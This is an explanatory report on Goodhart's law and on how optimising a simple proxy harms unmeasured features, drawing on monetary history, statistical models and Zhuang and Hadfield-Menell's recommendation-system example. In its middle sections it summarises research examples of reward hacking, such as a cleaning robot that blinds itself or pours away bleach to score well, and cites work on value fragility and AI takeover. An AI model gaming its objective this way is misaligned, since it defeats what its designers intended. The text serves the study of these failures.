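# Goodhart's law and the harm done by optimising simple metrics

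## What are the two claims?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s, and writers on public policy, regulation and machine learning now use it widely. The conditions for it are common because most things worth having are hard to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when simplified measures do harm, gives some familiar examples: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, and care about welfare and measure GDP.

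People often use "Goodhart's law" for a related claim, that optimising hard for any simple measure damages the things it leaves out, because the measure has far fewer terms than there are things that matter. This claim has no settled name of its own. We can call it "the high-dimensional argument", because it depends on how many features of the world can vary, and each of these counts as one dimension.

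### One city, two ways to go wrong

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the two claims. A city government judges its transport department by average traffic speed, measured by ten roadside sensors. Five sensors are on slow streets, where cars average 20 km/h, and five are on fast roads, where cars average 50 km/h, so the reported average is 35 km/h.

In one version of the story, officials move three sensors from the slow streets to the fast roads. Two sensors now read 20 and eight read 50, so the reported average climbs to 44 even though no car goes any faster. In the other version, the sensors stay in place and the department widens the roads. Cars now average 32 on the slow streets and 56 on the fast roads, and the reported average is again 44. Traffic really is faster, but the new lanes took land from two parks, the air along them is dirtier, and people on foot wait longer to cross.

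The two versions look identical to anyone who sees only the figure. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the figure still measures what it did before, and what has happened to the things it never covered. Moving the sensors makes the figure inaccurate but doesn't affect the parks, the air or the pedestrians, at least until somebody makes a bad decision based on it. Widening the roads harms all three, even though the figure remains accurate.

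Answering one question does not settle the other. The department could retime its traffic lights and perhaps get a true rise without harming anyone. It could also widen a few roads and move the sensors, doing both kinds of damage at once. An invented case can show only that the questions are distinct. Finding out how often real metrics fail in each way requires models and evidence.

### Metric, proxy and goal

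A metric is a quantity that people measure and use to judge or steer action. In the city, the metric is the sensor average. The goal, or true value, is what the people who chose the metric care about, all things considered. For the city government, that is presumably something like a good place to live, with tolerable traffic as one part of it. A proxy is a metric that people use in place of the goal because the goal is hard to measure or write down.

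*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts this in simple notation. For each possible state s of a system, G(s) is a number for how well the state meets the goal, and M(s) is its score on the metric. A regulator who knows too little to act on G(s) acts on M(s) instead. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold c and permits only states where M(s) is at least c. If the city requires an average of 36, many arrangements of streets, parks and crossings will pass, but few will pass if it requires 60, and those may look nothing like the present city.

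The rising threshold is one form of optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how far someone pushes the metric. Pressure can come from effort, as when staff work towards a bonus; from selection, as when a ministry keeps the managers with the best figures; or from computation, as when a program searches millions of options for the highest score.

An unmentioned feature is anything in the world that matters to the goal but isn't part of the metric, such as parks, air and the convenience of pedestrians in the city example. A side effect is a change in an unmentioned feature caused by raising the metric. Side effects can be good. For example, the wider roads might help ambulances reach patients sooner, but average speed would not measure that either.

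### Gaming, and what a metric stands for

Gaming a metric means raising it without improving the thing it stands for. It doesn't have to be dishonest. The officials who moved the sensors gamed their metric, and so does a computer program that accidentally finds a way to score well without doing the task.

Other writers use "gaming" more narrowly. Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, describe nine ways in which performance targets can misfire in Britain's National Health Service. They use "gaming" for only one of these, strategic behaviour such as holding back this year to make next year's target easier. They list separately "misrepresentation", the deliberate manipulation of data, and "measure fixation", the pursuit of success as measured rather than as intended. Their example of measure fixation is the "hello" nurse, employed by some hospitals that had to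 see emergency patients within five minutes, who merely made contact with each patient in that time. All three would be gaming in the broad sense whenever they improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Goddard and Smith also list "tunnel vision", the neglect of important areas that no indicator covers. This category fits the lost parks, and it doesn't require anyone to falsify or exploit a number.

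The phrase "the thing it stands for" is ambiguous. The sensor average stands for the speed of traffic, but the government wanted faster traffic because it expected this to make the city better. After the roads are widened, the average is still an accurate measure of traffic speed, but it may be a worse measure of the overall good of the city, since the average went up and the city may have got worse.

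Writers differ over which comparison counts. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse. That definition could cover the parks if the goal is the whole good of the city. They also concede that people have stretched the law in so many ways that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how machine-learning systems cause accidents, draws the line elsewhere. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster and its objective attaches no value to vases. The paper calls this a negative side effect. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut off its own vision. The paper calls this reward hacking, the usual term in machine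 learning for gaming, and lists Goodhart's law as one source of it. For example, a designer might reward the robot for using bleach, because a cleaner who uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, and the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. Under this scheme, the vase is not a case of Goodhart's law, and the parks would not be either.

Some of the argument over whether neglected features are "just Goodhart" is therefore about words. But the two versions of the city really are different, whatever one calls them. Using "gaming" only for the narrow comparison between the figure and the traffic keeps that difference clear.

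### Two senses of "externality"

People who make the high-dimensional argument often say that simple metrics produce externalities. In economics, an externality is strictly a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A family beside the widened road who had no say in the scheme and now breathe the exhaust bear such a cost.

In the loose sense, an externality is any harm that the metric does not measure, whoever suffers it. The two senses overlap, but some harms fit only one. Suppose a man counts his steps as a proxy for his health and damages an injured knee by walking on it to reach his daily number. The damage is an externality in the loose sense because his step count does not measure it, but an economist would not call it one because he made the decision and suffers the harm himself. Conversely, if the city added air quality to its metric, the exhaust would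 no longer be an unmeasured harm, but an economist would still call it an externality because it would fall on a family who had no say.

Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, comes close to the loose usage. He notes that public services have effects well beyond their immediate target, as when schools affect truancy and, through it, wider social problems, and he treats these effects as externalities that a measurement scheme is liable to miss. Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from externalities more sharply. They suggest that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. The high-dimensional argument needs only the loose sense, which concerns whether the metric registers a harm and not who bears it, so this report uses "externality"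 in that sense from here on.

### The high-dimensional argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many features of the world matter to the goal.
2. The metric depends on only a few of them.
3. The features compete for limited resources such as land, money, time and attention, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
4. An optimiser pushes the metric to the limit of what those resources allow.
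5. So the unmentioned features get worse, because the resources that sustained them go to the features in the metric.

Neth quotes one short version of the argument, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell says that when a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. He likens this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which the wisher gets exactly what he asked for.

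Each premise can fail. The second restricts the argument to what Neth calls a subset proxy, which depends on some but not all of the features that matter. Proxies can be faulty in other ways. The true value of a city might be αx + βy, where x is traffic speed, y is the area of its parks, and α and β are the weights residents give them. Officials who did not know the weights might maximise x + y, a proxy that includes both features but weights them wrongly. A metric might also track something nobody values in itself, such as the robot's use of bleach, because it usually accompanies something people do value.

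The third premise, competition for resources, explains why a gain in one place should cause a loss elsewhere. The city had a fixed amount of land, so more lanes left less room for lawns. Amodei and colleagues suggest a different reason to expect harm. People have arranged the world to suit themselves, so its present state already reflects their preferences to some degree. A disturbance made without regard to those preferences is more likely to make things worse than better. This reason is weaker because it establishes only a tendency, but it would apply even to a robot with unlimited space.

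The fourth premise limits the argument to metrics that someone keeps optimising. The argument implies little about a metric that people consult only now and then. A department that widened one bad junction and then stopped, for example, might never touch a park.

The fifth step also doesn't establish that the city is worse off, since faster traffic is a real gain and residents might reasonably give up a park for it. Neth separates the two points. In his version, maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its lowest possible level, it is bad for all of them to be at that level, and therefore maximising the proxy is bad. The middle step is a value judgement and needs its own defence. He uses the term "proxy failure" for cases where maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He is most concerned with cases where the goal at first rises with the proxy, then falls as optimisation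 continues.

### Goodhart's law beside it

Goodhart's law fits in one sentence: when people use a metric for control, the regularity that made it informative tends to break down.

Goodhart's law is about the link between a metric and what it stands for, and that link can break without hurting anyone. The city with the misplaced sensors has a useless number, but its streets and parks may be the same as before. The high-dimensional argument is about everything outside the metric, and it could hold even if the metric were flawless. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, shows how easily the two claims are confused. It tries to formalise Goodhart's law by finding a model in which optimising for something almost right gives worse results than not optimising at all. That is a much stronger condition than a loss of reliability, and the essay reports that it is surprisingly hard to meet. When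 the available measure is just a noisy version of the true objective, more optimisation often still improves the objective on average. Optimisation does net harm only when there is some problem besides an imperfect measure, and competition from neglected features is one candidate.

It is still an open question whether the harm to unmentioned features depends on gaming, or whether it can arise just because the metric is simpler than the world. The road-widening story doesn't settle this, because its answer depends on stipulated facts: land was short, the department kept pushing, and nobody with any power spoke up for the parks. A real city might differ on all of these points. The answer matters in practice, because a government that believed gaming was the whole problem would spend its money on guarding the sensors.

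## What does Goodhart's law say, and does it require gaming?

Whether Goodhart's law requires gaming depends on which version of the law one means. Goodhart's original remark was about a British episode in which a measure failed even though the people who distorted it did not care about the figure itself. Later writers turned the remark into a general warning about targets, and many of them had cheating in mind.

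### The British money supply

In the late 1960s economists disagreed about whether the amount of money in an economy was predictably related to incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England asked Goodhart, then one of its economists, to test this on British data. *The importance of money* (Goodhart and Crockett, 1970) set out the results. Its central tool was a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow and broad money. Narrow money (M1) is roughly cash and deposits that people can spend at once, and broad money (M3) adds deposits that earn interest.

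Since 1939 the authorities had held back bank lending mainly with direct controls, such as ceilings on loans. If, as this regularity suggested, higher interest rates reliably reduced the amount of money people wanted to hold, the Bank could control the money stock with interest rates and drop the ceilings. It used Goodhart's results as one argument for doing so. The new policy, called Competition and Credit Control, took effect in September 1971 and also ended a cartel under which the main high-street banks paid a standard deposit rate, two percentage points below the Bank's own rate.

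The relationship for M3 broke down within a couple of years. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper by Hacche, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was statistically significant. M3 grew by about 75 per cent over the period, while M1 grew by about 20 per cent. The M1 equation did better, with two significant errors.

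Hacche traces the difference to the reform. Once the cartel ended, the banks bid against each other for large deposits, which M3 included and M1 did not. Certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for such deposits, rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million between September 1971 and the end of 1972. At times banks paid more on deposits than they charged their best customers for loans. A company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it, which raised M3 even though the money wasn't spent on anything.

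Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, judges that much of the rise in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy, though he accepts there was an unsustainable boom. In February 1971 he had warned colleagues that M3 would mislead them after the reform, and had argued for watching M1 instead. The paper sent to the Treasury made this point only faintly.

Other economists argued that the authorities had let too much money into the economy, so that people held more than they wanted. Hacche replies that such an excess should have shown up in M1 too. But Goodhart concedes that M3 surged before inflation did, which convinced most British monetarists that broad money was the right thing to watch. Some doubt also remains about how stable the old equations were. *A transactions demand for money*, a later Bank article, concludes that it is misleading to say the M1 equation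 was stable before 1972 and broke down afterwards, because the earlier work had imposed too rigid a pattern of delays.

Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failures were in the measure each central bank had chosen to guide its policy. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he quipped that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Later research gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that Andersen compared developed economies in 1985 and found that, in each country, the measure of money that policy targeted behaved differently from the other measures.

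Round-tripping fits the broad definition of gaming, since it raised M3 without raising the spending it was meant to indicate. But the companies wanted the interest and the banks wanted market share, and neither stood to gain from a higher M3 figure. The regularity broke because the policy based on it changed what was profitable for banks and their customers.

### Wider wordings

Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law this way in 1996 and Strathern with popularising it.

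Strathern was writing about audit in British universities, and her sentence is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a statistical relationship between two quantities, such as money and income. Hers applies to any number used as a goal, such as a hospital's waiting times or a researcher's citation count. It is also more absolute, because it leaves out "tend to". The word "target" suggests people trying to hit it, and some readers take gaming to be part of the law. For example, in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, Parker takes it to predict that people will abuse and exploit the metrics used to evaluate science.

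Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is explicitly about corruption. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a test may end up with worse teaching as well as unreliable scores.

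In what became known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that equations fitted to past data are an unreliable guide to the effects of a new policy, because they reflect how people behaved under the old one. When the policy changes, people adjust and the equations' coefficients change too. The classic example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. If a government accepts more inflation in order to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation, and the trade-off weakens or disappears. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people are responding sensibly to new circumstances.

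*Goodhart’s law* treats the Lucas critique as the core of the law but adds that the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by mechanism into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Readers can then check which variants require someone to game the metric.

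Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. It doesn't require gaming, and it affects every imperfect metric. Such a metric contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing cases where the error happened to be favourable. The choice of monetary targets is a possible example. According to *Goodhart's law*, each country naturally picked the measure that had looked most stable up to then. With several candidates and a short record, that measure probably looked so stable partly through luck, so it should do less well after selection even if no bank changes its behaviour. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would only pull the chosen measure back towards the rest, and Goodhart observed that the chosen measures did worse than the rest.

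Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which the relationship between the metric and the goal was observed. A gauge might measure wind speed well in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. High readings would then go with far more damage than past records suggest. Oversimplified formulas can fail similarly. A straight line may closely fit a gentle curve over a short stretch, but anyone who follows it far enough in search of a high score will end up far from the curve. This doesn't require gaming either, because the relationship was only reliable within a certain range.

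In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship. Suppose a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model stops being accurate there. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. Similarly, in the British episode, the Bank's reform changed the conditions under which its equation had held.

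One kind of causal failure counts as gaming in the broad sense. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. If the teacher is also the person relying on the grades, there is no opponent and nobody else to deceive. Causal failure can also happen without any manipulation of the metric, as the windmills show.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the usual example, which may not have happened, British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the cobra population ended up larger than before.

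An agent can also exploit a metric without being offered a reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator selects on M<sub>R</sub> = G<sub>R</sub> + X, where G<sub>R</sub> is the regulator's goal and X is an error. An agent who knows this selects on M<sub>A</sub> = G<sub>A</sub> × X, where G<sub>A</sub> is the agent's own goal. For example, if a grant agency's scores depend partly on how polished an application is, a lobbyist could polish only the applications that serve the lobbyist's interests. Because polish would then go with those interests, the agency's threshold would select for both.

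Of the four variants, only the adversarial one requires a second party pursuing its own aims. "Goodhart's law" therefore has a narrow reading, in which people respond strategically to a metric, and a broad one, in which the metric stops tracking the goal under pressure for any reason. Campbell's law fits the narrow reading. Goodhart's 1975 sentence fits the broad one because it sets no condition on why the regularity collapses. An inspector who caught every cheat could still be misled by lucky scores, a formula applied outside the range where it holds, or the side effects of the inspector's own policy.

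### A metric with random error

The regressional variant is simple enough to work out exactly. Let M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Now suppose somebody observes M = 4. The goal and the error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must have supplied half of the total. The expected goal is therefore 2. The general formula for independent normal variables with mean zero gives the same answer:

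E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

At M = 4, the metric overstates the goal by 2 on average. At M = 6, the expected goal is 3, so the average overstatement is 3. The gap widens as scores rise, but a case that scores 6 still has a higher expected goal than one that scores 4. Somebody who knows the two variances can correct for the average overstatement by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

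El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between goal and metric among the top scorers changes as selection gets stricter. With normal distributions, it falls to zero, but extremely slowly. By their rough rule, if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the metric stays useful until selection reaches about one case in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is far stricter than nearly all real choices.

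### When errors can be enormous

Normally distributed errors do little damage because very large ones are almost impossible. An error of more than eight standard deviations is about fifty billion times rarer than one of more than four. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by roughly the same number, which is less than six in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples. Such distributions have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but still occur.

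Suppose the goal can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so that a random choice gives 0.5 on average. If the error follows a power law, raising the threshold on M at first raises the expected goal, but raising it further lowers the expected goal, which eventually returns to 0.5. At a threshold of 1,000, for example, the goal can contribute at most 1, so any case that passes must have a very large error, and an error that large is almost as likely to carry a bad case over the threshold as a good one.

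Past the peak, further optimisation does harm only in the sense that a lower threshold would have given a better result. The result is still no worse than ignoring the metric. Because the error is independent of the goal, a case with a higher goal value needs less luck to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a case with a lower one. The cases that pass therefore can't be worse, on average, than the whole population. This means that selection by threshold with independent error can't produce the net harm that *Constructing Goodhart* set out to model.

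If the error is instead exponential, which produces fewer extreme values than a power law, the expected goal levels off as selection gets stricter. If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal does, an extreme score usually means an extremely good case. When the error does, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among top scorers, though in one calculation the harm appeared only once selection had narrowed to about one case in four million.

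El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough warning for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between goal and metric across all cases, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, which most people would consider superb, that means selecting at least the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The one-in-four-million calculation shows that the warning is sometimes far too cautious, but a high correlation across all cases is still weak evidence that the metric tracks the goal among the few at the top.

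### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the error has nothing to do with how good a case really is. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it, first for normal distributions. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For a high threshold m, the expected goal among cases that pass is then close to

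m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 1/2, as in the earlier example. If the error has half the variance of the goal (a = 1, b = 1/2), the fraction is 2/3 when c = 0. It falls to 3/5 when c = 1/2, because more of a high score is then error, and it rises to 1 when c = −1/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for the case where the goal varies more than the error. They show that the expected goal then keeps rising with the threshold, even as the correlation between metric and goal among top scorers falls to zero.

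If the error varies more than the goal and tends strongly to move against it, a + c can be negative, and higher scores then go with worse cases. But a + c is the covariance between the goal and the metric over the whole population, so anyone who checked the metric at the start would have seen the problem and rejected it. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, a metric whose higher scores go with better cases at the start keeps that relationship, however strongly it is optimised.

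Heavy tails remove this protection. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, the error has a power-law tail, and very large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards 0, so optimising this metric hard enough would give worse results than choosing at random.

The expected goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then requires an even smaller goal. Doubling a high threshold divides the expected goal by about 4 if the power-law exponent is 3, and by about 16 if it is 5. This single constructed example doesn't show that lighter tails are generally worse, but it shows that predicting the effect on the goal requires knowing where large errors occur as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

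El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme example, in which the goal can be arbitrarily bad. The metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an analyst who tested for bias and noise would find nothing wrong. But the error has a heavier tail in worse cases. As the threshold rises, very bad cases therefore make up more of the scores above it, and the expected goal falls without limit.

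El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more familiar situation, a system that recommends content to a user. The designers choose a setting for the system by estimating how satisfied the user will be, but they underestimate how far the user's tastes will drift towards what the system has already shown. Across 100,000 candidate settings, estimated and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting produces a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting with the highest estimate, 61,099, produces only 986. They call the example suggestive but not compelling, because the model is very simple and they picked its numbers. However, no one in the simulation games the metric, and the estimate uses the same formula as the goal, with one number wrong.

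How often real metrics have errors like these is an empirical question that Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work. An error might depend on the goal for many reasons, including that the metric omits things the goal depends on. In all these versions of the law, from the M3 equation to the heavy-tailed models, the link between a metric and its goal fails. The models contain only the goal, the metric and the gap between them. They could represent a lost park only as part of that gap, and would not explain how pushing up the metric destroyed it.

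## How does optimising a simple metric harm what it leaves out?

To explain how optimising traffic can lead to the loss of a park, a model has to count parks separately from traffic and include a reason why more of one means less of the other. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents such a model. The idea behind it is about a decade older and came from writers who worried about what a very capable AI system would do with an incomplete list of human values.

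### Leaving out one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described an extreme version in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would look for good experiences for a while and then forever replay the best one it had found. Boredom makes people leave a favourite thing for something new and perhaps slightly less enjoyable. Without it, the mind would consider any hour spent on the second-best experience wasted.

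Another of his imaginary minds values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether the discovery, lover or friend is real. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He admits he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He concludes that several dimensions of human value, though not all, are so important that losing just one would leave the future worthless.

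The essay illustrates this claim more than it proves it. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. The claim also concerns minds powerful enough to reshape the whole future, which are far more powerful than a transport department. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, includes that condition in his definition of value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

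### Why variables go to extremes

Russell's remark about a system that optimises n variables for an objective that depends on only k of them comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier's essay compared fears of an AI takeover to religious superstition. Russell replied that the main worry was very good decision-making in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, rather than machine consciousness.

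Optimising a simple metric should push the variables it leaves out to extreme values, not just let them drift. For example, suppose a program plans delivery rounds to take as little time as possible, and its objective has no term for the drivers' rest. If cutting a minute of rest gets the parcels out even slightly sooner, the plan scores better. The same comparison applies to each further minute, and nothing in the objective can outweigh the time saved, so the program keeps cutting until rest reaches zero or some rule stops it. A human planner would probably stop much earlier, because at some point the drivers' exhaustion would matter more than a few seconds saved.

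Russell wrote that this will "often" happen, but it doesn't always. If rest made no difference to delivery times, changing it would not improve the objective. If tired drivers were much slower, the fastest plan would include some rest, even though rest isn't part of the objective.

A commenter in an online discussion, *On the fragility of values*, made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. The commenter observed that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. By-products can be useful too. If a beekeeper cares only about honey, the bees will still pollinate the neighbours' apple trees. Optimisation therefore destroys a feature omitted from the objective only if there is something to gain by cutting it.

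### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explicitly assume that gain. Their model has a "human", who can be any designer, and a "robot", which can be any system that acts on the designer's behalf. The human can change the world only through the robot and can't give it a complete list of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare this to a familiar problem in economics. Contracts routinely fail to cover every outcome because the parties overlook things, can't enforce some terms, or find it too expensive to write everything down.

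The model has the following parts:

- **Features.** A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>L</sub>), one for each feature the human cares about. Each feature has a lower bound b<sub>i</sub>, the least it can be.
- **Cost.** A function C(s) represents limited resources. A state is feasible, meaning that the robot could bring it about, only if C(s) is at most zero. Cost rises whenever any feature rises, so the robot can't increase everything forever.
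- **True utility.** U(s) measures how good the state is for the human. It rises whenever any feature rises.
- **Proxy.** The robot's objective, Û, depends on only J of the features, with J smaller than L. It rises whenever any of those J features rises.

The cost, utility and proxy functions are all continuous, so a small change in a feature never causes a sudden jump in any of them. The robot starts from some initial state and changes it gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the robot's route.

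As Neth notes, the same set-up can represent people pursuing a proxy, not just machines. The cost function creates the competition for resources that the high-dimensional argument depends on.

### A recommendation system with four features

The paper's worked example is a system that decides which posts or videos people see. Its designer cares about four features: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum A + B + C + D. The squares of the four features can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space.

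In the example, revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The system starts with a random or chronological ranking, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume is good for diversity and well-being.

Suppose A, B, C and D start at (3, 3, 6, 6). Utility is 18, and the squares add up to 90, slightly under the limit. A and B then rise together, at first with C and D unchanged until the squares reach the limit, and after that with C and D falling together to make room.

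| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true utility rises to 20, the maximum the constraint allows, and then falls to 14.14, well below its starting value.

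The trades go from good to bad because the budget of 100 limits the sum of the squares. Raising A from 3 to 4 uses 7 units of the budget, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Lowering C from 6 to 5 frees 11 units, while lowering it from 1 to 0 frees only one. At (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), each small gain in A reduces C by about 0.6 times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) the system gives up about seven units of C for each unit of A. The early trades are good because the service started with plenty of diversity and well-being and not much revenue or quality. The system keeps trading after the exchange becomes a bad one because its objective doesn't include what it gives up.

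The damage also comes late. Utility doesn't fall below its starting value of 18 until A and B reach about 6.68, when the proxy has made roughly 90 per cent of its possible gain. This timing depends on the order of the changes, however. The model also allows a clumsier system that sharply cuts diversity and well-being before it raises revenue. Utility would then drop immediately, though both systems would finish at the same point.

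A proxy based on something nobler than advertising would also have done harm. If the designers had managed to measure diversity and well-being and used C + D, the system would have driven revenue and engagement quality to zero, and utility would again have ended at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and in every case the system eventually lowered utility below its starting level.

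The number 14.14 depends on C and D stopping at zero. They stop there because the square of a negative number is positive, so lowering well-being from 0 to −1 would use up budget instead of freeing it. This differs from the general model, where lowering any feature always frees budget. A sum of squares behaves that way only above zero, so zero has to be the lower bound. On a real platform, making people miserable might bring in more revenue, and then well-being could fall further.

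### Theorem 1

The example illustrates a general result. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, if the process settles at a final state, every feature the metric leaves out is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process had settled at a state where some unmentioned feature was still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly wouldn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on it, but would free some resources, because resource use rises and falls with every feature. Those resources could then be used to raise one of the measured features by a small amount without exceeding the limit. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the process can't have settled at the old one.

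The fifth row of the table shows the step in numbers. At (7, 7, 1, 1), lowering D from 1 to 0.9 frees 0.19 units of the budget, enough to raise A from 7 to about 7.014. The proxy rises by 0.014 and true utility falls by 0.086. The proof works however small the gain is relative to the loss, as long as the measured feature gains something.

A real case could violate any of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the proxy always goes up with the measured features. A city that wanted an average speed of 36 km/h and gave no credit for anything faster could meet its target and keep its parks. The proof also assumes that every cut to an unmentioned feature frees something useful. The beekeeper gains nothing by keeping the bees away from the neighbours' trees, so the theorem doesn't apply to the apples. Finally, it assumes that the robot can adjust any feature and reach the best feasible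 proxy score, but most organisations and software have much less control than that.

The theorem also covers metrics that nobody values in themselves, such as the cleaning robot's use of bleach. Neth points out that the proof assumes the proxy rises in its features, but doesn't assume the same of true utility. If using bleach and cleaning floors compete for the robot's time, a robot that maximises bleach use will leave the floors as dirty as possible. Any correlation between bleach use and clean floors disappears as the robot shifts time from cleaning to using bleach.

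The theorem describes only the final state, not how fast the robot reaches it or the order in which the features decline. Neth observes that predicting anything about the short run would take stronger assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

### What the model leaves out

The model has almost none of the problems described in the previous section. In the recommendation example, A is the revenue the service really earns and B is the real quality of engagement. Nobody reports a false figure, and no random error can make a bad state look good. The proxy gives A and B exactly the weights they have in true utility, so each extra point on the proxy is a real gain, and all of the loss is in C and D.

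As a result, the gap between the proxy and true utility shrinks. This gap is C + D, the part of utility that the proxy misses, and it falls from 12 at the start to 0 at the end, when the proxy and true utility are both 14.14. An auditor who compared the two numbers would find them closer than ever, because the service has nothing left that the proxy doesn't count.

The model also has no strategic agent. The robot isn't hostile to the human and doesn't benefit from low well-being in itself. The model leaves out users who adapt to the rankings and video makers who study the system to get a better position, though a real platform has both. Neth lists uncertainty and strategic interaction among the factors missing from the model, and notes that every change in it comes from the optimiser. In reality, other people also affect the unmentioned features. Residents may campaign for a park, or a regulator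 may set a minimum standard, which could keep a feature from reaching its lower bound. Outside events could equally make things worse.

In this version, the designer also chooses a proxy once and never revises it. The paper later considers designers who intervene during the process.

### Whether the final state is bad

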